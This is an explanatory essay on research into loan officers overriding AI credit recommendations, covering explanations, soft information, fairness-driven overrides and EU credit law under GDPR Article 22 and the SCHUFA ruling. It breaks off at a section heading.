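An analysis that is expected to raise the chance from 50% to 60% gets a positive score, log 1.2, and one that is expected to lower it gets a negative score. The algorithm also accounts for what it could show next, and stops when nothing left is likely to help.

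In both the income and reoffending tasks of a second experiment, people who saw the chosen analyses were significantly more accurate and relied less on wrong recommendations than people who saw analyses selected in other ways. They also read fewer analyses, which suggests that part of the earlier problem was having too many analyses to read.

The result is encouraging, but the algorithm was largely responsible for distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones. GPT-4 wrote every analysis to support the AI's recommendation, so the algorithm could lead people away from a bad recommendation only by showing them arguments they were likely to find weak. People who reacted as predicted made the decision the algorithm was targeting, but they did not necessarily get better at judging the AI themselves. The method would work just as well with a target chosen for some other reason, so a lender could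 use it to steer its loan officers towards the decisions it preferred.

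## Loan officers with the final say at real lenders

Several lenders have let researchers study how their loan officers use AI recommendations. In most of these studies, officers with the final say did better than the AI on average. The improvement came from correcting a minority of cases, however, and at one lender officers made the outcome worse on more than two loans in five.

### When the reasons contradict the recommendation

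In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm judged loan applications together. Some evaluators had limited information about each applicant and others had rich information. Some in each group could also see the algorithm's rationale. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of Lu's research, the evaluators first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

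In all four versions, the final decisions were better than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone. Wang and colleagues counted correct refusals as well as correct approvals, so evaluators could not look better just by refusing more people. Showing the rationale increased how much value evaluators added when information was rich, but reduced it when information was limited.

The algorithm was already highly accurate, and Lu says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases where the algorithm was wrong and the evaluators corrected it. They turned away fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

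Evaluators and algorithms often judge applicants differently. Wang and colleagues found that this difference led to more overrides but not to better decisions. Overrides were more likely to help when they responded to what the researchers call self-contradiction, where the algorithm's reasons are inconsistent with each other or with its recommendation.

In a made-up example, an algorithm assesses an applicant for a small loan by adding up points for and against, and recommends approval if the total is zero or more. It recommends refusing this applicant, and the screen shows only the three facts that counted most.

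| Fact | Points | Does the evaluator see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve earlier repayments, all on time | +30 | Yes |
| Instalments would take a quarter of income | +20 | Yes |
| Phone number only two months old | −15 | Yes |
| Dozens of smaller facts combined | −40 | No |
| Total | −5 | Only the recommendation to refuse |

The three visible facts add up to +35, which supports approval. The refusal may still be right, since many weak signals can outweigh a few strong ones. But the evaluator has reason to doubt it, because the total is close enough to the cutoff that a small error could have changed the result, and the refusal depends on facts that were each too minor to show. An evaluator who saw only the word "refuse" would have had no reason to single out this case.

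This may be why disclosure made overrides more accurate without making them much more frequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. Without the rationale, evaluators override 70 recommendations, of which 38 are wrong and 32 are right, for a net gain of six good decisions. With the rationale, they override 74, of which 50 are wrong and 24 are right, for a net gain of 26. The net gain is more than four times as large, with only four more overrides. The same break-even rule explains how too much disagreement does harm. Once evaluators have dealt with the most suspicious cases, more and more of their further overrides reject recommendations that were right.

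Lu concludes that lenders should set rules for when staff may override the algorithm and regularly review how overrides affect wrong approvals and wrong refusals. For example, a rule could require a second look whenever the main reasons go against the recommendation.

### More data and explanations together

A companion experiment suggests why a rationale helps only when there is enough information to compare it with. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company. Based on the theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one, they expected a harder task and an explanation from the AI to prompt loan officers to use the slow one.

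Some officers saw 12 facts about each applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. Others saw about 60 more, most of which loan officers don't normally see. These included purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online gaming cards, and how often the applicant visited malls, cinemas or hospitals. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the share of loans that ended in default.

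| Who decided | Facts about each applicant | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, before the company used AI | 12 | 12.8% |
| Officers without AI | About 70 | 10.6% |
| Officers with AI and its explanations | 12 | About 10.3% |
| AI alone | About 70 | 5.2% |
| Officers with AI and its explanations | About 70 | 3.1% |

The AI accounts for most of the improvement. With the full data, it had about half the default rate of officers working without the AI. Officers who had both the full data and the AI's explanations lowered the rate by another 2.1 percentage points. Officers who had only the extra data or only the explanations did not improve on the AI's rate.

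A lender can achieve a low default rate without good judgement by refusing everyone who looks slightly risky. But Lu and Zhang report that officers with both the data and the explanations also predicted repayment more accurately, so greater caution is unlikely to fully explain their lower default rate.

The researchers found that seeing an unfamiliar fact in the explanation led officers to connect it with other facts they had overlooked. For example, the AI treated spending on online games as an important sign of creditworthiness, which put women at a disadvantage because men are more likely to play. An officer who learns that an applicant scored poorly for buying no gaming cards could look at her repayment record and decide that the missing purchases mean little. If another applicant scored well for buying many, the officer could check whether he can afford them. An officer shown only 12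 facts about an applicant would have little information for either check.

The officers' changes also narrowed the gap between men and women. Better reasoning may not be the only cause. In another microlending study that Lu worked on, human evaluators were biased in favour of women. Officers with the same bias would offset an AI's bias towards men even if they ignored its explanations.

This may be partly why explanations had so little effect in Cau and Spano's laboratory study, where participants saw about as many facts as Lu and Zhang's officers did in the limited version. Experience may also matter, and neither field experiment separates its effect from the effect of the data.

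In the microloan experiment, the officers worked from a file, as the AI did. Human review of a file also seems to have added useful information at LendingClub, the American platform whose loans Jakubik and colleagues used. The platform picked some borrowers at random for verification by a person after its algorithm had set an interest rate. In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) compared these borrowers with others who had identical credit profiles. The reviewers raised interest rates, and their increases helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate.

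A higher rate can itself push a borrower into default. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 funding shock at the platform to separate that effect from risk that was already there, and concluded that the reviewers had mainly recognised existing risk. They think the reviewers read the same data differently from the algorithm, and perhaps raised some rates to be safe. But verification can turn up new facts, such as a payslip that doesn't match the application, so the reviewers may have known a little more than the algorithm did.

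### What officers learn in an interview

An officer who talks to the applicant can collect soft information deliberately. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. Loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021. The company brought officers back in mid-2023. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer make up for high risk by charging higher interest, and stronger competition had led the company to seek a broader range of small businesses.

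The AI uses more than 20,000 variables, including data from the central bank's credit registry and records of personal spending. Its report recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company randomly assigns each application to a loan officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who helped them apply. The officer then makes the final decision on all four points and writes down the reasons, including anything learned in the meeting.

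Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers approved 161,846 yuan where the AI had recommended 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and set a term of about 25 months instead of 17. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms.

That estimate depends on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that, on the AI's terms, borrowers would have drawn proportionally less credit under the lower limit and been just as likely to default. Where the AI had recommended refusal, they assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at its average rate.

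The officers' advantage is also less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues trace most of the difference in profit to the loan amounts. Profit rose by about 9%, but the officers approved 27% more credit. This company almost always recovers what it lends, partly because China does not allow personal bankruptcy and partly because the company's collectors may put pressure on a borrower's relatives and business contacts, so lending more is usually profitable even if an officer has no special insight into the borrower.

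The study is more informative about when officers helped. Measured loan by loan, they added an average of only 0.2% of the amount borrowed, or about 210 yuan per 100,000 borrowed, and they reduced profit on about 43% of loans. The table below converts the effects that Chen and colleagues report into the same unit.

| Circumstance | How Chen and colleagues recognised it | Change in the officer's contribution |
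|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Longer notes; comments on business prospects, family support or referrals; an explanation for a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +220 to +460 yuan |
| Agency problems | Officer and borrower from the same hometown; application from a remote area; officer behind colleagues in loans approved | −600 to −1,000 yuan |
| Algorithm aversion or fatigue | Borrower with loans elsewhere; officer asking for data the AI had already used; peak hours and days around holidays | −230 to −1,470 yuan |

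An agency problem arises when someone acting for a company has different interests from the company. A loan officer, for example, may be lenient with someone from their home area or approve a doubtful loan to meet a target. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice even when it would give better results. One officer told researchers that, after ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model".

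These are associations, and an officer who wants to approve a larger loan may also write longer notes to justify it. But officers do not choose their applicants, and each comparison is between two sets of terms for the same borrower, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations. Each kind of agency problem cost the lender more than any measure of soft information gained it. A good interview can therefore leave the lender worse off if the officer has a reason to approve the loan anyway.

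In July 2024 the company began judging officers on the quality of their loans, including how many defaulted, as well as the number. Soft information then added more to profit and agency problems did less harm, but algorithm aversion and fatigue did more. Officers who answer for bad loans may feel more need to rely on their own judgement.

A lighter intervention had fewer drawbacks in another microlending experiment that Lu worked on. Evaluators reminded that they, not the AI, had primary authority over the decision processed information more deeply and used the AI's recommendations more discerningly. Their decisions were no less effective and took no more mental effort.

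Soft information can also lose its value. Many online lenders have drawn it from what applicants write about themselves, and *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* points out that better writing may convey this information more clearly or may only make the request more persuasive. In a further experiment that Lu co-authored, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model. When 15% to 30% had used one, evaluators approved more good borrowers and defaults did not rise. At 60% to 75%, the applications read so much alike that evaluators put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve loans, yet still approved more bad ones. Live conversation is probably harder to standardise in this way, which favours interviews.

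### Giving lenders a slider

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, compared two randomly chosen groups of lenders, whereas Chen and colleagues had to estimate how loans would have performed without the officers. The 428 lenders were suppliers offering trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All used scores and recommended credit limits from Credit2B, a credit information company whose advisory board included Costello. A neural network produced the scores by predicting whether each customer would pay late.

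Half of the lenders received a slider set to the recommended limit and were told to adjust it to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw the same scores and limits without the slider but could still depart from the recommendation when granting credit, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. After the slider was introduced, deviations from the recommended limits grew 18% more among lenders who had it than among those without it.

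The lenders with the slider did not lend more overall. They moved credit from some customers to others, and their increases were on average much larger than their cuts. Their portfolios later showed better payment behaviour and credit scores. The whole improvement came from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. Lenders with the slider did no better than those without it for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts.

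When a supplier was the lender, its knowledge of a small private customer was useful only where the model had very little data. The supplier had no advantage over the model if the customer had a social media account, presumably because most of the data the model needed was online.

Where lenders had to compete for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also won more orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that these lenders were accepting risk in exchange for sales. The neural network assessed only late payment, so a lender could reasonably override it to pursue another goal. In an experiment that measured only credit risk, these overrides would have looked like mistakes.

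### When the algorithm did better alone

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared underwriting by an algorithm with underwriting by people in a randomised experiment on car loans. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well on simple, low-risk loans, but their results worsened as loans became riskier and more complex, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider at points in the process where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. According to Chen and colleagues, the underwriters had an incentive to underprice loans to win business.

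Liu (2020) found a similar weakness in the officers of another small-business lender. Liu split their decisions into a part based on the coded data on file and a part based on soft information, then compared the first part with a machine-learning model. The model used the coded data much better, mainly because the officers paid attention to too few facts and overreacted to striking ones.

| Study | Who decided | What people could know that the model did not | Compared with | Result |
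|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang | Officer, after the AI's advice | Little, as both used a file | AI alone | Fewer defaults, but only with rich data and explanations |
| Chen and colleagues | Officer, after the AI's advice | What came up in the interview | Estimated profit on the AI's terms | Slightly more profit on average, less on 43% of loans |
| Costello and colleagues | Lender, adjusting the AI's limit | Experience of the customer | Lenders without the slider | Lower risk, but only for firms with almost no public data |
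| Jansen and colleagues | Either a person or an algorithm | Probably little about most borrowers | Each other | Algorithm more profitable, with fewer defaults |

The main difference is that Jansen and colleagues had people replace the algorithm, while in the other experiments people started from its recommendation. A person can be worse than an algorithm at underwriting whole portfolios and still improve its decisions by correcting a few of them. In the microloan experiment, for example, more than twice as many loans defaulted when officers decided without AI as when the AI decided alone, but with its advice and explanations the officers did better than the AI alone.

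The studies agree more in their details than in their headline findings. Both the car-loan underwriters and Chen and colleagues' officers did worse on complex cases; the officers added less when a borrower had loans elsewhere. Pressure to win business made people lenient in the car-loan, small-business and trade-credit studies. People did better when they had information the model could not get, or when they could check the AI's reasons against rich data.

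These differences suggest that an officer who can override the algorithm is likely to add little beyond errors and favours on a standard car loan with a full credit history, but that a lender has good reason to pay for an interview when a small firm has few records. Nobody has tested this division of labour within a single lender, and the studies also differ in country, loan type and measure of success.

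### Telling officers what the model lacks

If officers help mainly by supplying information the model lacks, they need to know what it lacks. A feature attribution usually lists only the most influential facts, so an officer can't tell whether an unlisted fact had no influence, had too little influence to be listed, or was not given to the model.

The right response to a new fact depends on which of these is true. The rule for updating an estimate is

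new odds of default = model's odds × (how common the fact is among similar applicants who default ÷ how common it is among similar applicants who repay)

Suppose a model puts a bakery owner's risk of default at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. In the interview, the loan officer learns that the owner's brother will cover any missed payments. Suppose also that the model has no information about family support, and that among applicants who look the same in its data, 10% of those who default and 25% of those who repay have such help. The odds then fall to 0.25 × (0.10 / 0.25) = 0.1. This is a risk of about 9%, so the officer should override the refusal.

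If the model's data already includes the brother's promise, "similar" applicants all have the same help, so the ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 20%. The officer should accept the refusal, however reassuring the brother sounds. In a middle case, the data includes regular transfers from the brother in the owner's bank records, but not the promise. The promise then adds a little information, and with a ratio of 0.8 the risk falls to about 17%, which is still too high.

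Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that without help, people tend to take the same weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's in every case, whether or not they know something it doesn't. A loan officer who did this would depart too far from the model's recommendation when they had no new information, and not far enough when they did. In an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products, this habit increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

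Telling participants which inputs the algorithm considered reduced their error by 25%, even though they weren't told how it reached its predictions. A further intervention, which encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, reduced error by 34%. These were online tasks about product demand, and loan officers with targets to meet might respond differently.

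A useful explanation for the bakery owner's case would therefore list the subjects the model has data on and those it has none on, such as family support or new orders. It would give the date of each source, so that the officer could spot a debt the owner has since repaid. It would list the records missing for this owner and any data that partly stands in for them, such as the brother's transfers. It would also show the estimated risk of 20% beside the limit of 15%, so that the officer knew how far a new fact would have to lower the estimate. A complete list of 20,000 variables would be too long to read, but an officer could search it for a fact that came up in the interview.

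Such an explanation might also help with one of the problems at the Zhejiang lender. Chen and colleagues treat an officer's request for data that the AI has already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion. But some of those officers may not have known that the AI had the data. If so, they counted the same facts twice without distrusting the algorithm, and a searchable list of inputs could have prevented the double counting.

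The drawback is that an officer who wants to approve a friend's loan would also learn which claims the model's data cannot contradict. The lender could require officers to record the new fact behind each override, and later compare how those loans performed. The Zhejiang company already asks for written reasons. The lender would soon notice if officers often cited a fact that made no difference to repayment, and could add a fact that did make a difference to the model's inputs.

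### When customers decide whether to follow the advice

Even when a banker has the final say on investment advice, the customer can still refuse it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied both the banker's and the customer's decisions at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The researchers built a machine-learning model to produce advice on these investments, then let bankers change the advice as they saw fit. The bankers changed it significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same.

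Next, the researchers approached customers at the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. The customers judged the risks and made a first decision alone, then received advice and made a final one. The researchers randomly gave each customer one of three versions of the advice: the AI's advice, labelled as such; advice that the bankers had finalised with the AI's help, with a label mentioning both the banker and the AI; or the bankers' AI-assisted advice with a label mentioning only the banker.

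Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part in it, especially for riskier investments, and they ended up with more money as a result. Mentioning the AI on the label as well made no significant difference. If customers had believed that a banker and an AI together give better advice than a banker alone, the joint label should have persuaded them more. In an online follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues found that the banker's involvement worked mainly by increasing emotional trust in the source of the advice.

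The bankers' final say thus helped customers without improving the advice. Customers gained because the advice was worth following, but Yang and colleagues note that a banker's involvement can reduce resistance to an algorithm "for better or worse". If the model had been wrong and the bankers had not noticed, the same trust would have led more customers to accept its mistakes.

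## Loan decisions in which people avoid explanations or override for fairness

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided who saw an explanation. At work, loan officers may be able to choose whether to open one. Besides mistakes, an explanation can reveal discrimination, for example that the AI gave an applicant a worse score because she is a woman. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, the economist Alex Chan (2026) studied whether people open such explanations, and what they do after reading them, when real loans depend on their choice.

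### Real loans and optional explanations

Chan (2025) worked with a private American lender offering interest-free loans of $10,000. Online participants acted as loan officers for two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. Under the plan Chan registered before the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. They knew that the lender would act on their answers if Chan picked them at random. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people and vary four factors.

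| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Pay | A fixed bonus of $0.50, or $1.00 that depended on repayment |
| How the borrowers differed | By race and gender, or by having an odd or even phone number |
| Access to the explanation | Automatic, none or optional; some of those with the option got a hint that the AI might use financial facts, or that it might use demographics |
| Content of the explanation | A vague description of the AI; the same plus the weight of each financial fact; or all of this plus the weight of race and gender |

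Some participants also chose whether to see the AI's risk ratings. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% looked at the ratings, but only about 45% looked at an explanation when they had the option.

Tying participants' bonuses to repayment made them more likely to look at the ratings. But it also made them 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper. The increase was about ten points in a version that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

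This seems odd, because someone who earns more when a loan is repaid should welcome anything that might expose a bad prediction. Chan interprets it as wilful ignorance. An officer who doesn't know that the AI penalised a borrower for their race can follow its recommendation and collect the bonus without feeling responsible for discrimination.

Two variations support this reading. When the borrowers differed by phone number instead of race and gender, the gap between the two pay groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. If participants with money at stake had only wanted to save time, they would have skipped the explanations in these variations too.

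More than half of participants passed up the explanation, but wilful ignorance accounts for only nine or ten percentage points of that avoidance. People also pass up explanations when fairness is not an issue. In a study of pricing decisions described in Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, about half of participants asked for an explanation of a surprising recommendation, and fewer asked when the recommendation came from an AI than when it came from a person.

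In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) suggest that people consider whether an explanation will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will add to what they understand. They can misjudge all three. Someone who trusts the AI may see no use in its reasons, and someone who has worked with it for weeks may wrongly think they already know them.

### What people do when they see a penalty

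When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. These figures imply a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so most participants still did not move towards equal treatment. Chan also paid participants for accurate estimates of how the loans would perform, and the results did not change after accounting for these estimates. Participants therefore seem to have made the extra overrides because they objected to race and gender counting against a borrower, rather than because they doubted the prediction.

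In a separate task, participants could punish another participant's choices by spending one cent to take a dollar from that person's bonus. They took an average of 13.3% of earnings from people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the rating. Avoiding this information may protect a loan officer's self-image, but it offers little protection from the disapproval of people who know the officer could have looked.

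Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether overrides of this kind also correct the AI's mistakes, using a task with known answers. They had 600 lay people read 14 short biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher. An AI made a recommendation for each biography and was right on eight of them.

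One group saw highlights from a model that used relevant words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Another saw highlights from a model that used pronouns, words like "husband", and words that correlate with gender, such as "dance" and "engineering". The third saw none. All three received the same 14 recommendations, so any difference in their overrides came from the highlights.

People who saw gendered highlights rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.5 among those who saw relevant ones. They also overrode 4.5 percentage points more of its recommendations, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*. Participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it most fair overrode 31%. But people who overrode more were no better at identifying wrong recommendations. Accuracy was between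 57% and 59.5% in all three groups, and accepting every recommendation would have given 57%.

The highlights did change how errors were split between women and men. All six of the AI's mistakes followed a gender stereotype, classing women professors as teachers or men teachers as professors. Without highlights, people wrongly classed 41% of the women professors as teachers, but only 22% of the men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from 19 points to 10, because people made the mistake less often with women and more often with men. Relevant highlights widened the gap, because they made the stereotyped recommendations look reasonable and people accepted more of them.

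An explanation may therefore prompt fairer results only if the bias is visible in it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a similar limit in a loan-decision experiment, where explanations helped people detect bias when the AI used gender directly, but not when it used a stand-in such as the applicant's university. The explanations also tended to make people agree more with the AI's biases.

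#### When professionals see the penalty

Professionals may not act on a penalty even when they can see it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose one borrower from each of several pairs. The borrowers had earlier played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The bankers' earnings depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had repaid.

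Some participants had an AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while others had an AI that used neither. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, and the instructions warned that relying on the biased AI could lead to discrimination. Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Participants without an AI had favoured women, while those with the biased AI favoured men.

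The grades were on the screen for every decision, so avoidance cannot explain this result. Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest another reason. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried showing people how biased the AI was overall. Their 48 lay participants decided whether to grant parole, using simulated AI advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 points without AI, 17 with advice alone and 11 with both advice and the chart.

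But participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and gaps based on fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance. Someone who is right 60% of the time about both groups, as these participants roughly were, would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points without any bias. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly. However, the gaps they found are close to those expected by chance, so the study is weak evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

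### Explanations that are useful only with other knowledge

People also undervalue explanations when fairness is not at stake. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants to predict whether a past borrower had repaid, and let them bid for an explanation of the AI's rating. The Harvard Business School AI Institute gives the example of a borrower with a two-year gap in employment whose loan the AI has rated high risk. The explanation would reveal whether the gap caused the rating.

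After participants said how much they would pay for the explanation, they learned for free that the borrower had spent the two-year gap studying full-time for a professional certificate, and they bid again. The new fact made the explanation more valuable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the AI rates borrowers high-risk for one of two reasons, the gap or heavy debts, and borrowers have gaps because they were either studying or dismissed. All four combinations are equally common, and the table gives the chance of repayment in each.

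| | Rating due to the gap | Rating due to debts |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower was studying | 70% | 20% |
| Borrower had lost a job | 20% | 20% |

A participant who knows neither reason sees an average repayment chance of 32.5% and predicts default. Learning only that the gap caused the rating, or only that the borrower was studying, raises the chance to 45%, so the participant still predicts default. A participant who learns both reasons sees a 70% chance and predicts repayment.

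The explanation is therefore worth nothing to someone who doesn't know about the certificate, because it never changes their prediction. Someone who does know would be right 55% of the time without the explanation and 75% of the time with it, so people should be willing to pay more for the explanation after hearing about the certificate.

Participants' bids instead fell by 25.6%. A harmless gap is a reason to doubt the rating only if the AI counted the gap against the borrower, but participants may have felt that the certificate settled the matter. When Chan explained this reasoning to participants in a short tutorial, their bids rose by 23.7%.

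The loan officer who heard about the brother's promise to the bakery owner had the same problem. Chan's result suggests that learning such soft information can make officers less interested in finding out what the model has already taken into account.

### Whether a fairness override is an error

Suppose an AI estimates an applicant's risk of default at 18%, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. The explanation attributes five percentage points of that risk to the applicant's race and gender. The loan officer approves the loan despite the 15% limit.

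If the lender's only aim is repayment and the 18% is accurate, the officer has made an error. The lender bears the expected loss, and an applicant who defaults is worse off too. An applicant's treatment may also depend on which officer reads the file. A model that uses race or gender is not necessarily unfair. Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases in which including such information helped historically disadvantaged groups. An officer who overrides a recommendation just because the explanation mentions gender could undo that benefit.

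The opposing answer is that the recommendation was wrong from the start. It is fair to hold an applicant responsible for her own debts and payment record, but not for the defaults of other people of her race and gender. A lender may have no right to use a prediction based on those defaults, even if it is accurate, and anti-discrimination law may forbid using it.

The second answer is more convincing about the penalty, but it does not justify every override. Without the five points, the applicant's risk would be 13% and she would get the loan. If the penalty had been two points, her risk without it would be 16%, and the lender would have refused her anyway. An officer who wants only to cancel the discrimination should therefore check whether the penalty changed the result.

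Subtracting the points gives only a rough answer. A model trained without race and gender might shift some of their influence to other facts, such as the applicant's university, and might be less accurate. When Gaudeul and colleagues removed gender and nationality from their banking model, its measured accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%. These figures come from a small set of participants in a game, but a lender that removes such facts from its own model would probably lose some accuracy too.

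A lender also has to decide what counts as a right recommendation before it evaluates its officers. Suppose an officer reverses ten refusals that were based on accurate predictions of repayment but were discriminatory. The reversals are errors if a recommendation only has to be accurate, but corrections if it must also be free of discrimination. Accuracy and fairness do not always conflict. ASU News reports that loan officers in the field experiment by Wang and colleagues made both more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

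### Making explanations optional

An optional explanation has little effect if few people open it. If 45% of officers read about a penalty, and reading about it changes 7.4 of every hundred decisions, the explanation changes only about three in a hundred across all officers. The figure could be lower if the officers who avoid the explanation are the ones it would influence. Paying officers according to loan quality helped the Zhejiang lender make better use of soft information, but Chan's findings suggest such pay could also make officers less willing to check for discrimination.

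Automatically showing loan officers the explanation removes the excuse of not knowing. Officers may still not act on it, as the professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues show, and an explanation that hides the bias behind reasonable-looking facts may make matters worse. Altiorem lists other measures that Chan's findings support, including requirements for particular uses, access for auditors, and training or decision aids for staff.

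Auditors are better placed than loan officers to look for discrimination. They can compare thousands of decisions, including those in which a university or postcode stands in for race, and their pay need not depend on whether borrowers repay. If they find a discriminatory penalty, the lender can correct the model once instead of relying on each officer to notice and override it.

Loan officers still need explanations to combine the model's prediction with what they know, but they may not foresee when an explanation will be useful. A lender could instead show them the relevant part of the explanation as soon as they record a new fact. For example, an officer who records that an applicant spent a two-year employment gap studying would see whether the gap had raised the estimated risk, and by how much.

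## Credit law: who decided and who must give reasons

A lender that lets its officers overrule an AI still has legal duties to the people it refuses. In the European Union, some of these duties depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. In the United States, the lender must be able to give reasons either way.

Maria, a made-up borrower, asks a bank for €10,000 to replace her car. A credit agency calculates a score from her payment history, card balances, recent applications and time at her address, and sends it to the bank. Her score is 138, below the bank's pass mark of 160, so the bank's software recommends refusal. A loan officer, who has the authority to approve the loan anyway, signs the refusal.

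### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

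Maria's bank could reply that an officer made the decision, and the credit agency could reply that it only supplied a number. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the agency's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her its data on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

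Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The Court held that calculating the probability that someone will repay can itself be a decision. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. It also significantly affected consumers, since the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer with too low a score "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly".

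Under the opposite ruling, borrowers would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of their scores. The agency would not have had to explain its logic, because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender generally could not have explained it, because it did not have the information. Maria's bank, for example, knows that she scored 138 but may not know how the agency arrived at that score.

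Under the judgment, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores if it has one of the three legal grounds and provides the safeguards that go with it.

#### Proving that officers are free to override

Under the SCHUFA test, the officers' behaviour matters legally. Suppose 1,000 applicants a year score below the pass mark at Maria's bank. If officers approve only five of them, the score effectively determines the outcome, even if the staff handbook allows officers to override it. If they approve 300 after looking at other information, the agency can argue that it only gives advice. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores, so different evidence about another lender could lead to a different result.

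The Court set no percentage, and override rates are easy to misread. A rate for all applications would include thousands of people with good scores whom nobody considered refusing. Even among applicants with low scores, a rate near zero could mean either that officers sign without reading the file or that they check every file and find the score nearly always right. The Court's test concerns how much influence the score has, so a bank might fail it in either case. Records of what the officers checked would at least show which case applied.

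The test could also encourage bad overrides. A bank that wanted to keep its agency's scores outside Article 22 could tell officers to approve more low-scoring applicants regardless of merit. This would raise its override rate but probably make its decisions worse.

SCHUFA concerned a score from an outside agency. A bank that runs its own model has the information needed to explain it, so one of the Court's main arguments does not apply to that bank. A court might still find that an officer who signs whatever the model recommends is not really deciding, but SCHUFA does not settle that question.

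Article 22 could still change. The Council of the EU announced in October 2026 that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the data protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council then had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### What an intelligible explanation contains

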